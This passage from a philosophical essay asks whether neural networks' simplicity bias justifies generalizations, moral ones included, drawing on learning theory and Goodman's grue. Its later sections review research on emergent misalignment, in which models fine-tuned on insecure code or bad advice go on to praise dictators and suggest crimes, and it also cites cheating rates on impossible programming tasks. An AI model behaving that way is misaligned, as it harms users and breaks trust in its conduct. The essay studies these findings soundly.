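| Tanh, Gaussian or sine unit | Squashes its input, peaks at one value or oscillates | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Multiplicative interaction | Multiplies signals by one another, as attention does in transformers | Raises complexity |
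| Extra width | Adds more units to each layer | No effect |

Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. An architecture can favour almost any level of complexity, depending on its parts. The team built an extreme example, a network whose weights directly set the strength and position of each wave in the image it produces. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other. When the team trained it on 40 per cent of the pixels of a photograph, it reproduced those perfectly, but its values for the remaining pixels looked essentially random, and the team calls it practically useless. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that all neural networks favour simple functions, but it could still be true of the networks that people use.

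Trained networks showed the same preference as untrained ones. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most half of M. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the team had scaled their signals to favour more complex functions.

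These findings make untrained GPT-2's preference for repetitive sequences weaker independent support. GPT-2 differs in overall design from a small fully connected network, but it contains residual connections, layer normalization and GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU. Teney and colleagues replaced the GELU units in untrained copies and measured the compressibility of 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each variant. ReLU units made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex. Larger signals also raised complexity, much as in the small networks. Transformers therefore seem to get their simplicity bias from the same components as those networks.

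Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) offer a better test because they share fewer of these parts: they are recurrent and rely on tanh units and multiplicative gates. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the average sensitivity of the functions that transformers and LSTMs computed with random weights. With large weights, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs did so much less often. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was lower. How closely the two architectures agree therefore depends partly on the conventional size of the starting weights.

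After training, transformers and LSTMs sometimes generalized very differently. When the task was parity over four relevant bits out of 40, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs got every training example right but did little better than guessing on new ones. For parity over all 40 bits, the results were reversed. Both architectures have been very successful in practice, yet they extended the same examples to new cases differently. The contrast may be smaller on ordinary text, since Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs on two collections of film reviews.

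Similar architectures can agree because they make the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data with some input bits randomly flipped but the correct labels kept, then tested them on clean inputs. Transformers did well when the target was a majority vote or parity over a few bits. On some of the majority tasks, with modest noise, a typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But when the target was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, transformers usually learned the wrong function, even though they scored close to the best possible on noisy data. They argue that the best rule for noisy inputs is usually less sensitive to input changes than the true rule, and that transformers tend to learn this less sensitive rule.

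Trained networks usually share an optimizer as well. In one of the networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, gradient descent beat typical random solutions by 30 percentage points after training on 30 images of digits, and by 13.5 points after training on 600. Some of the agreement between trained networks may therefore come from gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* offers preliminary evidence that the architecture still matters after long training. ReLU networks trained on a rapidly varying pattern and then on a smoother one eventually lost the rapid variation. But *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) rightly treats whether untrained transformers have a bias and whether training preserves it as separate questions.

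### Designs that survived

Engineers chose the parts these architectures share, so that choice also needs explaining. Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization became popular because researchers collectively searched for designs that work well on real data, and that such data mostly contain simple patterns.

In a follow-up study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automated part of this search by letting a program design the activation function. The program set the function's height at about 50 points and joined them with straight lines, so the function could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a small network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's accuracy on examples held out from training, using new random weights and a new split of the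 data each time. The team did this for more than 20 datasets.

For image classification, the program found little to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to the widely used GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that look nothing like the usual ones but work about as well. ReLU and its relatives are therefore one good solution among several for images, and which solution a search finds depends on where it begins.

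On other kinds of problem, the program moved away from ReLU and toward more complex functions:

- In regression, the network had to output the class of an image as a number instead of choosing from a list. Learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks tended to compute more complex functions.
- On 16 datasets of tabular data, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions about single features. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets it was low.
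- For 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with remainders, a single activation function learned on all of them together raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent.

A function tailored to a dataset should beat a generic one, so the gains alone prove little. It is more revealing that tailoring helped little on images, because this suggests that the standard design was already tailored to them. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that researchers settled on their designs by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. The evidence for this history is circumstantial, and the networks in the study were small. But this history explains both where the usual bias works well and where it does not, while a universal mathematical tendency would not explain both.

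### Quine's explanation of innate similarity

In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine asked why predictions based on people's innate sense of similarity turn out so well. He credited natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing. He knew this explanation uses induction to explain why induction works, and he accepted the circularity because he thought philosophy has no standpoint outside science.

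Researchers select network designs by benchmark performance, much as natural selection favours traits that aid survival. A design that memorizes its training data and fails on everything else, as the wave-based network does, scores badly, so few researchers copy it. Billions of people find two green leaves more alike than a green leaf and a blue flower, but they inherited this sense of similarity from common ancestors, so their agreement doesn't provide billions of independent confirmations that colour is a good guide. Architectures likewise borrow parts from one another and compete on many of the same datasets, so agreement among ten of them is closer to one independent confirmation than to ten.

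This also makes the bias similar to entrenchment. A history of selection supports a bias better than a history of use does, because researchers kept a design only if its predictions about held-out data came true. But selection by benchmarks, like evolution, cannot favour green over grue when T is still in the future, because every test so far took place before T.

A defender can accept all of this and reply that selection is a reason to trust the bias. People consult an experienced doctor because her diagnoses have usually been right, and her opinion may be more reliable than the independent opinions of ten strangers. If researchers kept the designs that predicted well, the bias of those designs contains information about the world, even though their agreement doesn't amount to many separate pieces of evidence.

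That seems right, but only for the kinds of problem on which selection took place. The case is strongest for image classification, where the automatic search found almost nothing better. It is also plausible for text, because transformers displaced LSTMs by doing better on language tasks, but Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that transformers may owe their success to other advantages, such as efficient training and the ability to connect distant words. For regression, many kinds of tabular data and algorithmic tasks, the record is evidence against the usual bias. Even for images, the record covers new pictures from the same collections, and it remains open whether it justifies trust beyond them.

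None of the datasets in these studies tested moral rules, so it is unclear which of these domains morality resembles. In image classification, a small change to the picture rarely changes the right label. In a table, changing a single entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Moral verdicts can change abruptly too. Riding off on someone's bicycle is borrowing if the owner agreed and theft if not, even though everything else may be the same. A preference for functions that ignore small differences would be a poor guide to such cases wherever the training examples didn't cover them. Other differences, such as the colour of the bicycle, should make no difference to the verdict. People who disagree about promises to the dead disagree about whether the recipient's death is more like the owner's refusal or the colour of the bicycle, and success at classifying images has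 no bearing on that.

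## Whether the bias gives a reason to trust a generalization

Benchmark success is a reason to trust the usual architectures on more problems of the same kind. The third premise of the argument from networks' bias is the stronger claim that when many networks are biased toward a generalization, their bias gives us reason to expect it to hold in new cases. Several areas of mathematics bear on this claim when the generalizations are about observable things such as emeralds, and the most famous result seems to refute it.

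### Every learner averages 50 per cent

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which the four kinds of stone can illustrate. A learner knows that the right answer before T is "yes" for green stones and "no" for blue ones, and must now answer for green and blue stones from T on. These two unseen inputs have four possible combinations of right answers, and the table shows how many of the two each learner gets right.

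| Right answers from T on | Learner that projects green | Learner that projects grue | Learner that always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green "yes", blue "no" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green "no", blue "yes" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes" to both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, each learner gets half of its answers right on average, and so would any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that the same holds for any number of inputs if we score learners only on unseen inputs and give every labelling the same weight. The theorems cover every way of extending a pattern, so they don't depend on how we answer Goodman's question of which extensions should count as induction.

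Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his view, for example, the standard practice of choosing whichever method predicts best on examples held out from training (cross-validation) has no better formal justification than choosing the method that predicts worst.

The weak point is the equal weighting. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely whatever the learner has seen, then after a thousand green emeralds the next is still as likely to be another colour as green. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a random universe in which nobody can learn anything, so all learners unsurprisingly do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that one could also average over unequal weightings, and that these favour each algorithm as often as its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the unsupported assumption from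 the labellings to the weightings, and that Wolpert has to justify it.

They keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This is still a problem for premise 3, because a learner that projects green fails in a world where emeralds are grue, and no theorem excludes such a world. The networks' bias can be a reason for trust only if we have some other reason to think it suits our world.

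### Are real data simple?

Goldblum and colleagues, who found a bias toward repetitive sequences in untrained GPT-2, think we can tell from the data whether they have structure. Almost no random strings can be compressed much. The probability that a random string of bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one in 10²⁹ random strings could be shortened by 100 bits.

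Goldblum and colleagues therefore used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets. The better a network predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take to record. For photographs and most of the tabular data sets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, even after counting a compressed copy of the network and the software to unpack it. This makes it implausible that the labels were random. They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. Because random labels cannot be compressed, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing when the labels are random and the data set is large enough, even on the data it has seen.

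This is a good reply to Wolpert's equal weighting of all possible target functions. It relies on measuring complexity in a fixed programming language, but the choice of language hardly matters for large data sets.

The discovery that real records are compressible doesn't help with grue, though. Take a record of a million emeralds, half of them from before T. If all are green, a few bits describe the record. If they switch to blue at T, the description needs about 20 more bits to specify T's position among the million. Either record shrinks from a million bits to a few dozen, so compressibility counts against random labels but not against grue. To predict the color of the next emerald, we need a measure of simplicity fine enough for 20 bits to make a difference, and at that scale the choice of language matters again.

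The claim that real data are simple also rests on induction. The data sets people have examined were compressible, but they were all collected before time T, so they fit "data are compressible before T and random afterwards" equally well. Researchers also tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these data sets may not be typical even of past data.

### A guarantee and the cases it covers

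Another theorem that Goldblum and colleagues use doesn't assume that the world is simple. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h on a list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

- R(h) is the probability that h gets a new case wrong.
- R̂(h) is the share of the training examples that h gets wrong.
- P(h) is a weight that someone gives to h before seeing the data. The weights of all the rules add up to at most 1.
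- δ is the risk we accept that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.
- n is the number of training examples.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. The probability that its training error falls below its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). We divide the total risk δ among the rules in proportion to their weights, so each rule h gets δP(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. A rule with a larger weight gets a larger share of the risk and therefore a narrower margin.

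If the weight of a rule falls exponentially with the length of its program, log 1/P(h) grows in proportion to that length, so shorter rules get better guarantees. This does not prove Occam's razor, because the theorem holds for any weights chosen before the data come in. In the earlier example, English speakers gave green a weight of 1/2 and grue a weight of 1/32. After 1,000 examples without an error, and with δ at 5 per cent, their guarantee is that green is wrong on at most 4.3 per cent of new cases and grue on at most 5.7 per cent. Grue speakers, who reverse the weights, get equally valid limits of 4.3 per cent for grue and 5.7 per cent for green.

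The theorem can support both green and grue, even though they differ on every emerald from T on, because a "new case" here means another independent draw from the source of the training examples. If 1 per cent of the draws came from after T, the chance that 1,000 draws would include none of them would be about one in 23,000, so the training set would almost certainly contain some emeralds on which green and grue differ. If every example comes from before T because the later emeralds are not yet available, those later emeralds are not draws from the same source, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

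The theorem supports premise 3 within its range. An architecture and a way of drawing its weights fix the prior P(f) before training, so P(f) can serve as the weight P(h). When a network's bias strongly favours a function and that function fits a large sample, we have a good reason to expect few errors on more cases of the same kind. (P(h) has to be independent of the sample, which is doubtful for popular benchmarks because researchers selected architectures partly by their results on them.) But a network with grue and bleen as its inputs would provide an equally good reason to trust grue, and neither reason covers cases after T.

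### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it was a mistake to ask for more. Most standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that reflects what the user is willing to assume. Theory can show that a method finds nearly the best rule in whatever model the user supplies. This guarantee justifies cross-validation over its opposite, even though no theorem justifies any particular model.

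Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Hume supposed that all inductions rest on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sober replies that every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption that every induction needs. (Likewise, everyone has a mother, but nobody is everyone's mother.) A prediction about emeralds might rest on the assumption that minerals keep their colour, which is much more modest than a claim about nature as a whole. But that assumption still needs support from earlier inductions about minerals. They admit that this regress remains.

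Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that theory can at least support the claim that a good model should be simple, if simplicity is a property of the whole set of rules. The relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or capacity, which is the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. Rules that divide the square of mangoes with one straight line can label three mangoes in all eight ways, unless the three lie on a line, but cannot label any four in all sixteen ways, so their capacity is three. Capacity can differ sharply from the length of a formula, since rules based on a sine wave need only one adjustable number but have infinite capacity.

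By a central theorem of statistical learning theory, a learner can be guaranteed to find nearly the best rule in a set, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set's capacity is finite. The lower the capacity, the fewer examples the guarantee requires. Sterkenburg calls the resulting case for simplicity a means-ends argument, because anyone who wants the guarantee has to keep the set simple, as far as their knowledge of the problem allows.

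Unlike program length, capacity doesn't depend on language, because renaming the rules doesn't change which patterns they fit. For the same reason, it cannot give a reason to prefer "green" to "grue". A set containing only "all emeralds are green" has a capacity of zero, and so does a set containing only "all emeralds are grue". Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that his results linking the simplicity of rules to their credibility would have been the same for any other set with the same number of rules.

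Another problem is practical. Modern networks can fit random labels, so the set of functions they can compute is far from simple. In a 2025 sequel, also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* but subtitled *Regularization*, Sterkenburg therefore considers a learner that starts with a very rich set of rules. The learner arranges these rules in nested sets of growing capacity and accepts a rule from a later set only if it fits the data sufficiently better.

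Suppose there are 100 nested sets with capacities from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th set, the margin of error is a little over half of what it would be without the ordering. If the best rule is only in the last set, the margin is about 2 per cent wider. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, and the learner can usually tell from the training error and the selected set whether the ordering has helped. It is therefore sensible to trade some fit for simplicity even without knowing whether the truth is simple.

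This is the best argument for a simplicity preference in this literature, and it answers John Norton's view that simplicity is merely a stand-in for particular facts about a domain. But it supports only fixing some order of preference in advance, not any particular order. Sterkenburg states that the theory cannot determine the series of sets. Someone who puts "all emeralds are grue" first makes the same gamble under the same conditions. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs a reason to prefer the order that networks happen to have.

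Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point to one advantage of starting with short descriptions. A learner that knows nothing about its target can start with the shortest description and try longer ones until it reaches the target, but it can't do the reverse because there is no longest description. They regard this as a practical convenience and add that any other countable quantity with a lowest value would do. Grue speakers have the same advantage, since their language also has shortest descriptions. Even Louis, who helped to discover the networks' bias and to prove the ceiling on complex functions, doesn't think that results of this kind make simple hypotheses more credible.

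### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

Another mathematical tradition, formal learning theory, does not assume that old and new cases come from the same source, so it can be applied to emeralds examined after T. Learning theorists study which methods are sure to reach the truth eventually, and which of those do so most efficiently. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, applies the theory to a version of the riddle in which someone examines emeralds one by one, knowing that either all are green or they are green up to some point, which could be anywhere in the sequence, and blue from then on.

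Schulte wants a method to meet three requirements:

- It must eventually settle on the truth, whichever hypothesis is true.
- No other method that does so may be at least as fast in every case and faster in some.
- In the worst case, it must change its mind as few times as possible.

The natural method predicts green until a blue emerald turns up. It changes its prediction at most once, since the first blue emerald reveals the switching point. Another method might predict, after nine green emeralds, that the switch comes at the tenth. If the tenth is green, this method must eventually predict that all emeralds are green, or it would never reach the truth if they are. The fiftieth emerald could then be blue, forcing a second change. A method that waits before making any prediction avoids this risk but fails the requirement of speed. Schulte and Kevin Kelly proved that only the natural method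 meets all three requirements.

This argument does not depend on vocabulary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) notes, grue speakers can also count changes of mind, and they would recommend the same method in their own words. The asymmetry comes from the list of hypotheses, not from an initial assumption that grue is less plausible. As long as only green emeralds have appeared, a switch to blue could still come later, but a single blue emerald settles which hypothesis is true.

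The result therefore depends on the list. If it contains only green and a single version of grue, with one fixed T, either choice may require one change of mind, and the method has no preference. David Chart went further and constructed a list for which Schulte's requirements favour grue. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the candidates are:

- all emeralds are green
- all emeralds are grue, with one fixed T
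- emeralds are green before T, blue from T until some later moment, and green ever after (one candidate for each possible moment)

A learner that starts with grue will change its hypothesis at most once, either at T or when green emeralds reappear, whereas one that starts with green may have to change at T and again later. The last group of candidates looks contrived in English, but a grue speaker would describe each one as "grue until some moment, bleen from then on", just as an English speaker describes grue as "green until T, blue from then on".

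Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts that Chart's construction is correct. He replies that his theory is for deciding what to infer from a given list of hypotheses, not for choosing the list. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the difficulty for premise 3 is choosing the list, because deciding which patterns to take seriously is much the same task as deciding which predicates are projectible. The theory also gives no assurance that the next emerald will be green, only that its recommended method will eventually reach the truth with the fewest reversals.

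Daniel Steel compared the two traditions in *Testability and Ockham's Razor* (2009) and argued that they converge on Goodman's riddle. On his account, statistical learning theory distinguishes hypotheses by something like Karl Popper's degrees of testability, and links testability to low predictive error. In Schulte's version of the riddle, "All emeralds are green" has a capacity of zero, since a single blue emerald refutes it. The family "green until some moment or other, then blue" has a capacity of one, because it can accommodate either colour at any one chosen position. So green is more testable than grue with an adjustable date. It is no more testable than grue with one fixed date, and Schulte's method has no preference in that case either.

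Capacity also depends on what counts as one piece of data, as Steel observed. If we treat each pair of observations as a single observation, the capacities shrink. Sterkenburg replies that the number of data points shrinks too, so the guarantees remain consistent. This reply saves the theorem, but it also confirms that the theorem assumes the data have already been divided into cases.

### Features that people cannot recognize

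All of these arguments take the rival predicates from human language. Human language has no names for the features that make image-recognition networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, yet *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* presents evidence that these features can support accurate predictions about new cases.

In the best-known adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence. An image designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures, and they tend to give it the same wrong label, although researchers at first took such mistakes for quirks of one network or its training data.

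Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images, whose labels look wrong to a person, and found that the networks then classified ordinary photographs well. When they instead removed from the training images the features that small alterations can disrupt, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features that mislead networks therefore carry information about what a photograph shows, although people cannot see them. Several groups, some of them sceptical at first, reproduced and extended these findings.

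This matters for premise 3 because the features are projectible in the sense that past instances are a good guide to new photographs, and networks with different architectures learn the same ones. Yet people don't project them and have no entrenched terms for them, as they do for "green". If agreement among networks is a reason to trust a generalization, it is also a reason to trust generalizations that look absurd to us. Rejecting those because they look absurd would mean still using human judgement as the standard.

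Their success is also limited in the way one would expect from the theorem about training samples. The features work on photographs from the usual sources but fail on deliberately altered images.

Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts before they can decide which of the networks' features belong in science. Some of the features may be artifacts, like the streaks of light that a camera lens adds to a photograph. Such a streak can help predict where the sun was, but it is not part of the scene. He does not conclude that networks represent nature more accurately than people do. The gap between people and networks may also be narrower than the panda example suggests. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people meaningless-looking images and asked which label a computer would assign, and for most of the images they guessed correctly more often than chance.

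Quine expected mature sciences to replace people's innate sense of similarity with whatever predicates their best theories needed. On that view, a feature that no human can recognize might belong in biology if it helped to predict how proteins fold. Biologists can test such a prediction in a laboratory without perceiving the feature, but there is no comparable test for moral verdicts.

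## How language models extend moral examples

Experiments can at least show which moral generalization a network draws from its examples. The fourth premise of the argument from networks' bias is that what holds for other predicates also holds for moral ones. For this to be true, networks must prefer some moral generalizations to others, and the preference must come from the networks and not from the people whose words they learned.

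Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a small set of requests and answers. Suppose all the answers give bad medical advice. They fit both a narrow rule (give bad advice about medicine) and a broad trait (do harm), which would lead to different answers to requests on any other subject.

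### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance.

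*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of their controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because the code is nearly the same and only the apparent intention differs, so what spread to other subjects was not just a habit of writing bad code.

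Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. In every area, training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, whether the errors were subtle or obvious, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model sees no example answers and only receives a score for each of its own. Because a score carries very little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

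The finding has held up in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice.

The size of the effect is much less stable. In Nadaf's tests on a model with 14 billion parameters, the teaching control failed. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of answer length. With lengths equalized, the models could go back and forth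 between misaligned and aligned.

### How broad is the broad rule?

"Do harm" is also too simple a description of what the models learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representation to measure how close 822 questions that people had put to chatbots were to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes of format cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

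In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on each of the twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more easily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write a harmful medical critique.

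The models therefore project something between the narrow rule and the broad trait, roughly "answer harmfully when the request is of this kind". Which requests count as the same kind depends on how each model represented them before fine-tuning.

### How hard is the narrow rule to learn?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked why training doesn't stop at the narrow rule. They first made a model that followed the narrow rule by training it on bad medical advice and adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The penalty was based on how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from their original values. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. So the network can represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

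They then compared the narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

- For a weight change of a given size, the general solution had a lower loss, meaning that it fitted the bad medical advice better.
- When they added random noise to the weight changes, the narrow solution's fit deteriorated faster. If they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow solution drifted toward the general one.
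- The general solution had a larger influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

The last comparison suggests an explanation for the other two. If the model already uses a direction in its internal space to predict many kinds of text, a small push along that direction has large effects. Learning the narrow rule requires the same push plus something to cancel it everywhere outside medicine.

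A different training schedule might still lead to the narrow rule without a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. None of the 29 schedules produced a model that fitted the bad advice at least as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This agrees with the result from Soligo's group, though it covers only one model and one set of examples.

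These measurements look like a simplicity bias, but what counts as simple depends on the starting weights. In the experiments on untrained networks, a function counted as easy if random weights often computed it. Here a rule counts as easy if learning it takes only a small change to weights already trained on a vast amount of human writing. The pretrained model plays much the same role as the reference machine in the theory of program length, where a rule has a short program if the machine already contains its parts.

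### Training toward good conduct

If networks are biased towards broad moral concepts, training on good examples should generalize, as training on bad ones does. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They used a small model that they had trained only to be helpful, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They wrote four short constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. Another model revised answers to fit each constitution, and they fine-tuned the small model on the revised answers.

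In the narrow versions, all 500 safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. Even the worst of these models gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often across a broad range of harms. The models also tended to acquire the outlook behind their examples. Those trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and those trained on Kantian refusals did the reverse. The subordinate outlook carried over least clearly.

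Del Pinal and colleagues call this property projectability, citing Goodman. They suggest that an ethical outlook projects well if pretraining has given the model a robust representation of it, so a sound moral theory could project badly because few people have written from its point of view. They did not measure how well the model represented each outlook beforehand, so this part of their account remains a hypothesis.

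OpenAI found a similar effect in a much larger training run, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14 to 40 per cent.

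Models extend good and bad examples in much the same way. They tend to learn broad traits rather than narrow rules, and the examples determine which trait they learn.

### Architecture, pretraining or fine-tuning

This preference could come from the architecture's own bias, the concepts a model acquires in pretraining, or the fine-tuning procedure. Only the architecture's bias would support the argument. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad generalization as an open question, but the experiments narrow the possibilities.

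None of these results isolates the role of the architecture. The effect appears in GPT-4o and in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but these are all transformers pretrained on large collections of human writing that presumably overlap a good deal. To isolate its role, someone would have to pretrain networks with very different architectures on the same text and then fine-tune them on the same narrow examples.

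Askin and colleagues come closest. They pretrained a small transformer on artificial sequences, using tasks that each had two valid answers, such as the last item of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to give the first variant everywhere, then trained it for ten steps on the second variant of one task in one domain. For that task, the second variant rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On other tasks, the rise ranged from zero to 78 points.

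Neither variant has any moral content, so broad generalization doesn't require moral concepts. But the model had already learned both variants in every domain during pretraining, so it had a general alternative to switch to. When the second variant's share of the pretraining data rose from about a third to 100%, the spread to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest.

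For models trained on real text, the most direct evidence about pretraining comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained several models of the same design with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only what the text said about AI. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned of two actions in risky situations 45 per cent of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the text, reduced this to 9 per cent. The gap persisted after identical further training. Because the models shared a design, the difference must have come from the text. The experiment shows that pretraining shapes a model's conduct, but it did not involve narrow fine-tuning, so it does not show that pretraining explains why conduct learned on one subject spreads to others.

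Studies of models' internal signals help to close that gap. Nadaf had a model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described in the instructions as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its signals differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences had a component in common across four unrelated subjects. Removing this component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none. It also removed the bad medical advice that the training was meant to teach, so the narrow behaviour seems to depend on the same component as the broader misalignment. The model had already had instruction training, so it is unclear whether the component dates from pretraining.

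Wang and colleagues used a tool trained on GPT-4o's pretraining text to find a related feature, which they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that activate such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, so the form of the examples matters as well as their moral content.

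Erosion of earlier safety training can't fully explain broad misalignment, though *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes it as the main effect of fine-tuning. Wang's team got the same misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The experiments with format show that fine-tuning influences how far misalignment spreads. But supervised training, reinforcement learning and all of Zhang's schedules led to broad misalignment, and Soligo's group needed an explicit penalty to prevent it. Most likely, pretraining supplies the broad concept and fine-tuning selects it. The architecture's contribution is still unknown.

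### Pretraining as entrenchment

If that reading is right, the preference for broad moral concepts resembles Goodman's entrenchment, because a pretraining corpus is largely a record of people projecting predicates, or applying them to new cases. People call acts cruel in novels, court reports and arguments about football, and a representation of cruelty that works across subjects helps a network predict all this text. No grue-like moral word is in common use, so the network has no comparable representation for one.

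An act is "grong" if it is wrong and done before some future time T, or permitted and done from T on. Every cruel act so far has been both wrong and grong. "Cruelty is always wrong" and "cruelty is always grong" therefore fit all past judgements equally well, but the second implies that cruelty will be permitted from T on.

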